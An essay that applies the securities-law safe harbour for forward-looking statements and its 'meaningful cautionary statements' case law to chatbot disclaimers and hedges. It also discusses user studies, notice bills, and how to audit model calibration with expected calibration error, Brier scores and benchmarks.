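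The Third Circuit ruled against the investors in 1993. Its opinion, in Justia's *In Re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, lists the prospectus's warnings about intense competition among casinos, the Taj Mahal's lack of operating history and its unprecedented size for Atlantic City. The court reasoned that nobody who had read these warnings would have given the prospectus's optimistic sentence much weight, so the sentence was immaterial. It regarded the "bespeaks caution" doctrine as a new name for an old principle, that a court must read a statement in context. Every federal circuit now accepts the doctrine in some form, according to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements*.

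On this reasoning, a warning protects the company because it changes what a reasonable reader believes, so one that leaves readers as confident as before shouldn't protect anyone.

### The safe harbour of 1995

Companies wanted a defence that would end cases sooner, and Congress gave them one in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which it passed over President Clinton's veto. A court can apply the text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, in four steps:

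1. The speaker must qualify. The safe harbour covers companies that already file public reports, people acting for them, and some outside reviewers and underwriters.
2. The statement must be forward-looking. The definition includes projections of revenue or earnings, management's plans, predictions of economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these.
3. No exclusion may apply. Among other things, the safe harbour leaves out initial public offerings, tender offers, financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules, and companies that a court convicted of certain crimes or ordered to stop breaking the antifraud laws in the previous three years.
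4. One of three defences must succeed. Either the company identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements", or the statement was immaterial, or the investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading.

A figure for last year's sales gets no protection, even if it appears in the same sentence as a forecast.

The third defence makes companies harder to sue over forecasts. Recklessness is normally enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5, but a claim over a forecast requires actual knowledge that it was false or misleading. If the speaker was a company, the investor must show that an executive officer made or approved the forecast with that knowledge.

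The safe harbour probably excludes initial public offerings because investors have little else by which to judge the company's forecast. When a company has reported its results for ten years, they can compare its forecast with that record. The safe harbour also applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case over a forecast it covers.

Executives also make predictions aloud, such as on conference calls, where reading out several pages of risks would be impractical. The statute allows a short spoken warning that a statement is forward-looking and that actual results might differ materially, as long as the speaker also points to a readily available document containing the full warnings. That document must meet the same standard as a written caution.

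### Why boilerplate fails

The statute doesn't define "meaningful", so courts have had to work out what it requires. One of the clearest failures to meet the requirement was American Express's warning that deterioration in the market for risky debt could lead to further losses. In May 2001 the company reported a quarterly loss of $182 million on a portfolio of such debt and predicted that losses over the rest of the year would be "substantially lower". Two months later it announced a further loss of $826 million.

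In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the Second Circuit considered this warning close to boilerplate. As the law firm Paul Weiss (2010) summarises the court's objection, American Express had in effect warned investors that if its portfolio deteriorated, there would be losses in its portfolio. The company had also used the same language in earlier filings, before its managers received the bad news. It still won the case, because the investors hadn't alleged enough to show that any executive actually knew the prediction was false.

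A longer warning isn't necessarily better. Baxter, a maker of medical products, forecast that its revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens" in 2002. Its warning listed many risks, including interest rates, competition, manufacturing capacity and product testing. When its second-quarter results fell short, its shares dropped from $43 to $32. Investors alleged that Baxter had known about several problems, such as a sterility failure that destroyed more than $10 million of products.

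Judge Easterbrook (2004), in *Asher v. Baxter*, admitted that the statute's safe harbour is close to circular. It matters only when a company's disclosures are false or misleadingly incomplete, and whenever they are, an investor can argue that the warning must have been inadequate. He judged the warning by what the company knew when it made the forecast. A company must name the principal risks it faces at the time, but it doesn't have to predict what will go wrong. Baxter had left its warning unchanged while it closed plants and lost products, which suggested that the warning might have omitted the most important risks. The court let the case proceed so that the investors could find out whether it had.

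Easterbrook also said Baxter could have given a more useful warning by disclosing how far its own estimates varied, for example that growth would probably be between 8% and 18%. He decided the statute doesn't require this, partly because a company may be unable to put a probability on events such as a vote in Congress.

### Risks that have already happened

Harman International, an electronics company, told analysts in April 2007 that it would sell 618,000 portable navigation devices in its financial year. It had sold 300,000 in the first nine months, so it needed to sell more than that in the last three. Investors who later sued said that much of its stock was already obsolete because Harman had changed the design. Harman missed the forecast by more than 200,000 units.

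Harman had warned that competitors might bring out better products and that its own new ones might fail. Judge Rogers (2015), in *In re Harman*, held that these warnings didn't protect the forecast, because they treated obsolescence as something that might happen when, according to the investors, it already had. She required a warning to be specific to the company, tailored to the forecast and consistent with the facts at the time. In September 2007, Harman's managers gave another optimistic forecast with essentially the same warnings, although the problem had become much worse. She took this as further evidence that the company hadn't tailored its warnings.

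A warning about a hypothetical risk can itself also mislead. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on millions of users. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), a divided Ninth Circuit let investors sue over the warning because it presented something that had already happened as only a possibility.

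Rubens, Kramer and Liu (2025) argue that this was a mistake, because reasonable investors understand that risk warnings are about the future and infer nothing from them about the past. The Justice Department took the opposite view in a brief to the Supreme Court, which heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 and then dismissed it without deciding the question.

Rubens and her co-authors have a point about the word "could". If a restaurant warns that its kitchen could cause allergic reactions, few customers will conclude that it has never caused one. But a customer would want to know that it caused three last week, because that suggests a higher risk. The Ninth Circuit's rule therefore makes most sense when the company knows of an event that would substantially change a reader's estimate of the risk.

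### Can a good warning protect a speaker who knows better?

Suppose a company publishes a forecast that its chief executive knows is false, but adds specific and accurate warnings. Courts and scholars disagree about whether the safe harbour protects the company.

Horwich thinks a meaningful warning protects a company even if it knew its forecast was false. The statute joins the defences with "or", so a company that gave such a warning doesn't also need the defence based on lack of knowledge. In the report accompanying the final bill, legislators also told courts not to examine the speaker's state of mind when judging a warning. Congress wanted judges to be able to dismiss weak cases by reading the documents, which they couldn't do if investors could reopen the question by alleging bad faith. The Second Circuit also read the defences as separate in *Slayton*, though it called the treatment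 of known risks a "thorny issue" and suggested that Congress might clarify it.

Brinker replies that this reading allows fraud as long as it comes with enough warnings. He accepts that the defences are separate but argues that a warning isn't "meaningful" if it hides what the speaker knows. Under his proposal, a warning would have to reasonably reveal any knowledge that the forecast is or will be false. Courts sympathetic to this view often cite the example of a hiker who tells a companion that there might be a ditch ahead, knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

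If a company has lost its largest customer and warns only that it "may lose customers", the warning fails under the rule in *Harman*, whatever anyone believed, because it misdescribes the facts. The two readings therefore differ mainly when the company has disclosed every important fact but its executives privately expect a worse result than they forecast. Horwich would protect the forecast and Brinker wouldn't. Judge Rogers avoided the question, and SCOTUSblog's *Harman International Industries, Inc. v. Arkansas Public Employees Retirement System* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2016.

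Horwich has the better reading of the statute, but someone drafting a new rule should prefer Brinker's. Investors who know all the facts can ignore the executive's forecast and make their own, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has no other information and can't allow for what the company has withheld.

### What the safe harbour did to companies' disclosures

Congress hoped that companies would publish more forecasts, and at first they did. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) compared 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies before and after the law. In the first year, more companies forecast their earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of being sued, as one would expect if the law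 caused it. But the study covered only one year and a few industries, during a technology boom that may have encouraged forecasts anyway.

The law also seems to have improved the warnings of the companies most likely to be sued. Nelson and Pritchard (2016) found in *Carrot or Stick?* that when risk warnings were voluntary, these companies listed more risks, updated the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably than others. After the SEC made risk warnings compulsory in 2005, the other companies largely caught up.

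In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to judge warnings inadequate when they were longer and contained more boilerplate. Courts condemn boilerplate in principle, but a company still seems to be safer if it lists everything. If a drafter adopts the word "meaningful" without a more definite test, AI companies will probably list everything too.

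### From forecasts to chatbot answers

The permanent notice under a chatbot's answers fails Judge Rogers's requirements. It is the same whether the user asks for the capital of France or the safe dose of a medicine, and it gives no reason why the particular answer might be wrong. It is equivalent to "all businesses are risky", which Easterbrook considered no better than telling the buyer to beware.

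Such a notice is of little use to readers. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about voting and gets 14 wrong, roughly the average rate in the October 2026 test. The notice appears under every answer, so a voter who heeded it would have to check all 100. If the chatbot instead expressed doubt about 20 answers, including ten of the wrong ones, the voter could catch most of the errors by checking those 20. The company would remain fully responsible for the four wrong answers that the chatbot gave without a hedge.

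A meaningful caution from a chatbot would attach a doubt to one claim and give the reason, as in "The deadline is October 20, but I found that date on last year's page, and the county may have changed it." A voter who reads this learns which fact to check and why. The reason must also be true, so the chatbot can't cite a page it never opened.

A company could also attach a warning to a whole subject. If its own tests show that the chatbot gets a third of voting questions wrong, it could display that figure above every answer about voting, with a link to the election office. This is close to the range of outcomes Easterbrook wanted from Baxter. Such a warning is also easier to build than a reliable hedge for each claim, because the company only has to recognise the subject of the question. The company could hardly rely on "can make mistakes", because that notice presents a measured failure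 rate as a mere possibility, much as Facebook's warning did.

The comparison with securities law fails at the second step of the statute, because the safe harbour never covers statements of present fact, such as a registration deadline, the limit on a landlord's deposit or the side effects of a medicine. If a legislature enacted a word-for-word copy of the safe harbour, the law would cover a chatbot's prediction of next year's mortgage rates but not a misstatement of today's.

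Congress also protected forecasts because no company can know its future sales, and investors are better off with an uncertain forecast than with none. That reason applies only partly to a present fact such as a registration deadline, which someone does know. The model may not have access to that information, and a user may still be better off with a doubtful answer than with none. A hedge on a present fact therefore deserves protection only where the system couldn't readily check the fact. If a chatbot can search the web and the county publishes the date, it should look up the date rather than say "I think it's October 20."

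Securities law's treatment of separate warnings also transfers badly to chatbots. Easterbrook let Baxter rely on warnings that its press releases and executives hadn't repeated, because the investors were suing over the market price. Professional traders read everything, so the warnings would have affected the price along with the forecasts. He accepted that the result would differ for an investor who had personally read or heard a false statement and relied on it. Every chatbot user is in that position, so a warning in the terms of service shouldn't count.

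The actual-knowledge defence would be even less suitable. It would protect almost everything a chatbot produced, because no executive officer approves individual answers.

The exclusions and the rule for spoken statements are more useful. A drafter could withhold protection from a company that a regulator recently sanctioned for false answers, and from subjects such as drug doses, where an uncertain answer may be worse than none. A voice assistant could say briefly that it is unsure and send the details to the user's phone, if those details would be adequate in writing.

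### Whether hedges change what users believe

Experiments suggest that a hedge can change users' decisions, but its wording matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave most of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. A company that wanted the legal benefit of a hedge without putting users off would have an incentive to choose the impersonal version.

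A long, confident answer can also outweigh a hedge within it. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence for hedges that vary with the model's confidence. It also means a court should judge a hedge as part of the whole answer.

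A disclaimer can make people more suspicious of a model's advice, but it gives them no way to tell good advice from bad. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test, or estimate quantities in pictures, and then reconsider after seeing a model's advice. They compared several ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages. These reduced reliance on bad advice but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model, because they also rejected good advice.

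Models may help users most when they express moderate uncertainty. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play a word-guessing game with help from a model. Those whose model expressed medium uncertainty trusted it more and played better than those whose model sounded very sure or very unsure. A word game has little in common with a medical decision, so a legal standard shouldn't be based on this result.

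Hedges also don't work equally well in every language. In *Humans Overrely on Overconfident Language Models, Across Languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou found that people reading Japanese were more likely than people reading English to rely on an answer despite its hedge. A company that tests its hedges only in English therefore can't assume that translating them protects its other users.

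Giving readers something to check may help more than changing the tone. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a second experiment by Kim and other colleagues, with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong, but they relied less on wrong answers when the model also provided sources.

All of these were short experiments in which people knew that researchers were studying their answers. Permanent notices probably work less well in daily use, because a chatbot user may see the same notice thousands of times, and people stop noticing what they see constantly. Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings, and found that visual processing dropped sharply by the second time a warning appeared.

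Together with the cases, these results suggest four conditions for a hedge to count in the company's favour:

1. It appears next to the claim that turned out to be false, in the same answer.
2. It gives a true reason for the doubt, or tells the user where to check.
3. The company knew of nothing that made the risk much greater than the hedge implied.
4. The system could not easily have checked the claim itself.

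If the chatbot is asked about the deadline for returning a deposit in California and says only "I think it's 30 days," its answer fails the second condition. Suppose instead that it has no search tool and answers, "I believe it's 30 days, but states set different limits and I may be confusing two of them, so check California's Civil Code." That answer is still false, but it meets the first, second and fourth conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the company's test results. If they show that the chatbot gives the wrong limit for most states, "may be confusing" understates how unreliable its answer is.

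The third condition also gives companies an incentive not to test their models, because a company that never tests its model won't know of any problems. A drafter should therefore limit the protection to companies that have tested the model on the subject and kept the results.

### Laws that require a notice

Some legislators would make the permanent notice compulsory. New York's Senate Bill 934, which Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in January 2025, would require the operator of a generative AI system to display a conspicuous notice in its interface that the output may be inaccurate. Clyde Vanel introduced a matching bill, A3411, in the Assembly. Bills from the 2025–26 session that don't become law have to start again in January 2027.

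Such a law is easy to obey and enforce, since an inspector can check the screen. But the major chatbots already display such a notice, so the law would change little for most users. Meanwhile, the answers themselves have become less cautious. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put medical questions to successive generations of models and found that the share of answers containing a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. Some of the decline may be reasonable because newer models are more accurate, but that can't justify removing nearly all warnings on subjects where a model still often fails.

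California requires a more specific notice in healthcare. Since January 2025, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to say so in the message and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read the message first. The notice doesn't mention accuracy, but patients receive it with the message it concerns and can act on it. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have a licensed professional check the text.

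The main danger of a compulsory notice is that companies will use it as a defence. After Congress required health warnings on cigarettes, manufacturers argued that the law barred lawsuits over inadequate warnings, and the Supreme Court partly agreed in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992). AI companies can already make a similar argument, because a Georgia court counted ChatGPT's warnings in OpenAI's favour in a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A legislature that requires a general notice should therefore state in the law that displaying it does not limit anyone's liability for a false answer.

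## Measuring whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A hedge is useful only if the model attaches it to answers that are more likely to be wrong. A single answer can't show this, so an auditor has to collect many answers, group them by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right.

### Two scores for the same thousand answers

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 1,000 questions and requires a confidence level with each answer. The chatbot uses three levels.

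| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 430 | 86% | 9 points overconfident |
| 75% | 300 | 216 | 72% | 3 points overconfident |
| 50% | 200 | 104 | 52% | 2 points underconfident |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

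ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |cₖ − aₖ|

N is the total number of answers, nₖ is the number in band k, cₖ is their average stated confidence and aₖ is the share that were right. For this chatbot, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.058.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy averages about six points, but it is largest in the top band, where users have the least reason to check. Answers given at 95% confidence were wrong 14% of the time, when they should have been wrong 5%. A legal test should therefore examine the top band separately rather than rely on the average alone.

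The auditor can also show that this gap is too large to be due to chance. If the chatbot's true accuracy in the top band were 95%, it would get about 475 of the 500 answers right, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 4.9. It got 430 right, which is more than nine standard deviations below 475. The gaps in the other two bands are small enough that they could be due to chance.

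The main alternative to ECE is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and yᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. With a stated probability of 95%, a right answer adds 0.0025 to the total before averaging, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. A model's expected score is best when the stated probability equals its real chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, a stated probability of 70% scores 0.21 on average, and one of 95% scores about 0.27.

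The chatbot in the table has a Brier score of 0.175. A second chatbot that also gets 750 of the 1,000 questions right, but states 75% confidence every time, has a worse score of 0.1875. Its calibration error is zero, but its stated confidence doesn't tell users which answers to check. Relative to the second chatbot's score, the first chatbot's miscalibration adds 0.0044, while separating its stronger answers from its weaker ones subtracts 0.0169.

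A useless model can satisfy a duty that requires only calibration. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a weather forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day.

The Brier score isn't enough either, because it also rewards accuracy. A model that is right 98% of the time and always claims to be certain is slightly overconfident, yet it scores 0.02, far better than either chatbot. A contract could limit the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in the top band, and also require a better Brier score than the model would get by stating its average accuracy every time. The first chatbot would exceed the gap limit but meet the Brier requirement. The chatbot that always says "75%" would meet the gap limit, because it has no answers in the top band, but fail the Brier requirement.

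Overconfidence is also easier to correct than ignorance. The deployer of the first chatbot could display "86%" wherever the model produces "95%", and adjust the other two levels in the same way. On these 1,000 answers, the calibration error would fall to zero and the Brier score to about 0.171, without the model learning anything new. This is a good reason to think a calibration duty is fair to developers. But a correction based on geography questions may not work for medical questions, so the deployer would have to check it on each subject.

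### Where the confidence figure comes from

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The deadline is October", for example, a model might give "20" a probability of 0.8. The developer can read these probabilities directly, and they indicate the model's confidence fairly well on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. They are harder to use for ordinary sentences, because the probability of a claim is divided among the many ways to word it. Kalai and Vempala point out that some early language models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were calibrated word by word and still produced mostly gibberish. Many companies also don't let outsiders see the token probabilities of their best models.

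An auditor can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works on any chatbot and needs only one query per question. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that for models trained on human feedback, stated numbers were usually better calibrated than token probabilities. But the number is generated text, so it may depend on how the auditor words the request.

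Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. OpenAI researchers did this with SimpleQA, a 2024 test of short factual questions, asking each question 100 times. Answers that a model gave more often were more likely to be right, and for one model, o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy. When asked to state their confidence as a number, the models consistently overstated it. Repetition takes more computation, however, and it can't detect an error that the model makes every time. A chatbot that always wrongly gives November 4 as Election Day would get a confidence of 100%.

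Users rarely see a model's numerical confidence estimates. They see words such as "probably" or "I think", or no hedge at all. A legal test should measure the confidence the product displays, because a model could produce well-calibrated numbers for an auditor and still give customers every answer in the same assured tone. The hidden numbers would still be useful evidence, since they would show that the company could have warned its users.

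### Putting numbers on "likely"

To audit hedging words, the parties have to agree on what the words mean. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but learned that a reader at the State Department had assumed much lower odds. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

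US intelligence agencies now use a standard scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own.

| Wording (intelligence / IPCC, where they differ) | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
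| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

Intelligence analysts call an 85% chance "very likely", while climate scientists using the IPCC's scale call it "likely". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The intelligence scale suits an audit better because its ranges meet only at their edges, so almost every answer fits just one range.

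Neither scale covers phrases that chatbots often use, such as "typically" or "as far as I know", so a contract would have to add them. The contract would also have to put unhedged statements in the top band, since a reader will take "The deadline is October 20" as close to certain. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the test by removing every hedge.

Models seem to understand phrases that express uncertainty better than they use them. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belem and colleagues found that eight of ten models translated these phrases into numbers much as people do. But the numbers also depended on whether the statement containing the phrase was true. An auditor who uses a model to sort hedges into bands should therefore show it only the hedge, not the claim.

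Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) compared how decisively models worded their answers with how consistent those answers were when the models were asked again. The two matched poorly, and models often answered decisively even when their other attempts gave different answers. In a 2023 test called ClimateX, researchers asked models which confidence label the IPCC's experts had attached to a statement. The highest accuracy was 47%, and models tended to overstate the experts' confidence when it was low or medium.

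Newer models have replaced all of those in these studies and may well follow a scale better. A deployer can also write the scale into the model's instructions, then measure before release whether the model uses "very likely" for answers that are right 80% to 95% of the time.

### What training does to calibration

Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated token probabilities, because it penalises a model for giving a continuation too much or too little probability. Later training can undo this. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows that the model's calibration error on a multiple-choice exam rose from 0.007 before later training to 0.074 after it. Kalai and Vempala describe this as a trade-off, in which the model hallucinated less but its probabilities became less reliable.

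Damani and colleagues (2025) avoided this trade by adding a Brier score to the reward used in training, which improved the model's calibration without reducing its accuracy. For a drafter, the GPT-4 figures mainly show that a developer's evidence must come from the version it sells, because a model that was well calibrated at an earlier stage may no longer be.

A model's score also depends on its settings. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. Its Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. A company could pass an audit at the standard setting and then save money by serving customers at the low one, so a contract should specify the setting as well as the model.

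### How well calibrated current models are

ConfidenceBench is one of the few recent tests that score stated confidence directly. Models must give an answer and a probability for each of its 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some questions have answers that a model could hardly have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. Lower scores are better, and random guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score of the 15 models, at 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

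A model can score worse than random guessing without being less accurate than a guesser. Flash-Lite scored poorly mostly because it was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of books. It was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, so its calibration depended heavily on the subject. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost as well as the best models, though one volunteer is a weak basis for comparing models with people. Newer models have replaced most of those tested.

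Other benchmarks measure whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, contains difficult factual questions about business, health, law and other subjects. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't lower it. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. The name is misleading, because a rate of 50% doesn't mean half the model's answers are false.

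Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, or roughly 70% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% of the questions right and only about 5% wrong. When Carbon gave a definite answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable.

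Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of just 4%. But a low rate doesn't make a model useful. On an older version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question.

Models have improved quickly on this measure. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the leading models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Earlier in 2026, it found that GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, at 57%, but had a net score of 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly. A drafter who relied on the 2025 results would set the standard much too low.

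The developers' own reports are harder to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on Fable 5.1 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, gives Mythos a net score of 0.57 on the public AA-Omniscience questions, or 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale. Fable scored 46 in the independent test, although the two versions are the same underlying model. Much of the difference probably comes from the benchmark's October revision, which removed questions that had become too easy. Fable's safeguards also pass some requests to other models. Anthropic adds that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong answers.

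OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different kind of test, based on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. These figures can be compared with the 4% for Gemini 4 Argon only if the tests use the same questions and definition of a hallucination.

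Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, also has models state their confidence. When the exam appeared in early 2025, GPT-4o answered about 3% of the questions correctly but was nearly always confident, which gave it a calibration error of around 90%. That result now mainly shows how badly calibrated an older model could be on questions beyond its ability.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's confidence on much harder problems, open conjectures in geometry. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated its chance for each. After an audit removed 13, it tried to settle the other 87. If we randomly pick one conjecture it settled and one it didn't, there is about a 71% chance that it had given the settled one the higher probability,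 compared with 50% for random guessing.

This measures ranking, and a model can rank its answers well while being badly calibrated. If it had overstated every probability by 20 points, the order and the result would be the same. Good ranking is still valuable because a developer can correct the probabilities afterwards, as in the example of the first chatbot. This correction can't help a model that gives every answer the same probability.

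### Must a calibrated model hallucinate?

Kalai and Vempala's "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" proves a much narrower result than its title suggests. A developer might still cite it to argue that a duty of calibration is self-defeating.

Suppose that a fifth of the documents in a training corpus each state a fact that appears nowhere else in it, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A standard statistical estimate, known as Good–Turing, then implies that about a fifth of new documents from the same source will state facts that the model has never seen. If the model's output has the same proportions as the source, about a fifth of what it generates must be unseen statements too. But the model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and there are far more false ones. Nearly all of that fifth will therefore be false. In simplified form:

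hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The proof assumes that the training documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change, and that each contains at most one fact and no errors. It also assumes that false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others to be true. The model generates text without a question from a user. Some of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it really is, since real training data contains errors. But Kalai and Vempala accept that the minimum hallucination rate could also be lower in the real world, for example because documents usually contain several facts.

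"Calibration" also has a different meaning in the theorem, where it compares how often a model generates a piece of information with how often that information appears in natural text. A regulator would compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. If a chatbot guesses a stranger's birthday and says the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, the date is probably false, but the stated confidence is about as accurate as it could be. The theorem doesn't rule out a model that is calibrated in the regulator's sense and makes few confident errors.

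A developer can also reduce the minimum by training the model to depart from the proportions of its source, for example by repeating only well-documented facts. This raises the miscalibration term in the formula. Kalai and Vempala say that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues later extended the analysis to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know", which doesn't count as an error. A company whose chatbot can decline to answer therefore can't use the theorem to excuse a confident guess.

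The theorem also covers only arbitrary facts, and its minimum is high only where many of them appear once in the training data. California's limit for returning a deposit appears on many web pages, so the theorem gives no reason for a model to get it wrong. Kalai and Vempala reach the same conclusion about invented books and articles, because real publications usually appear in many places. The same is probably true of most published court decisions, so the theorem would be no excuse for the fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca*.

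### Choosing the questions

The result of a calibration test depends heavily on its questions. The best source is a random sample of what users ask the product, with personal details removed. OpenAI's set of flagged conversations is useful for finding weaknesses, but the company warns that error rates on it are much higher than in normal use. Such a set would also make a calibrated model look overconfident. If an auditor selects questions because earlier models got them wrong, the answers that a similar model gives with 95% confidence will be right less than 95% of the time, even if its confidence is accurate across all the questions users ask.

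The auditor should keep most of the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. Artificial Analysis published 600 of its original questions, a tenth of the set, and kept the rest private. When it launched the revised version, it compared 86 models on the public and private questions, and their net scores differed by only 0.2 points on average. That suggests developers hadn't tuned their models to the public questions enough to matter. A contract could use the same check, and a large gap between the two scores would be a reason to replace the public questions.

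The contract should also require a separate result for each important subject. Suppose that, of the 500 answers the first chatbot gave at 95% confidence, 400 were about geography and 100 were about voting. If 376 of the geography answers (94%) and 54 of the voting answers (54%) were right, the combined accuracy would be 86%. That figure alone wouldn't show that the chatbot was well calibrated on geography but far too confident on voting.

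The model also declines some of users' questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. This works for multiple choice, but an open question such as "When is the deadline?" has no natural guessing rate. For open questions, the auditor should report refusals separately and apply the contract's limit on them.

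### Bands and sample size

The boundaries between confidence bands can change the measured calibration error. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 70%, and gets 80 right in each group. With separate bands, the calibration error is 0.10. If one band covers everything from 70% to 90%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 80%, so the measured error is zero. The contract must therefore fix the bands before anyone sees the results.

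Using many narrow bands makes a calibrated model more likely to fail by chance. If an auditor tests ten bands, and each test has a 5% chance of failing a calibrated model, the model has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Three or four bands are probably enough, with the strictest requirement on the top one.

Small samples also inflate ECE, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to it whichever direction they go. On 1,000 answers divided among the three bands as in the table, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.016. On 100 answers, the average would be about 0.05, nearly as high as the overconfident chatbot's. If a contract sets a maximum ECE without a sample size, a company could breach it just because the test was small.

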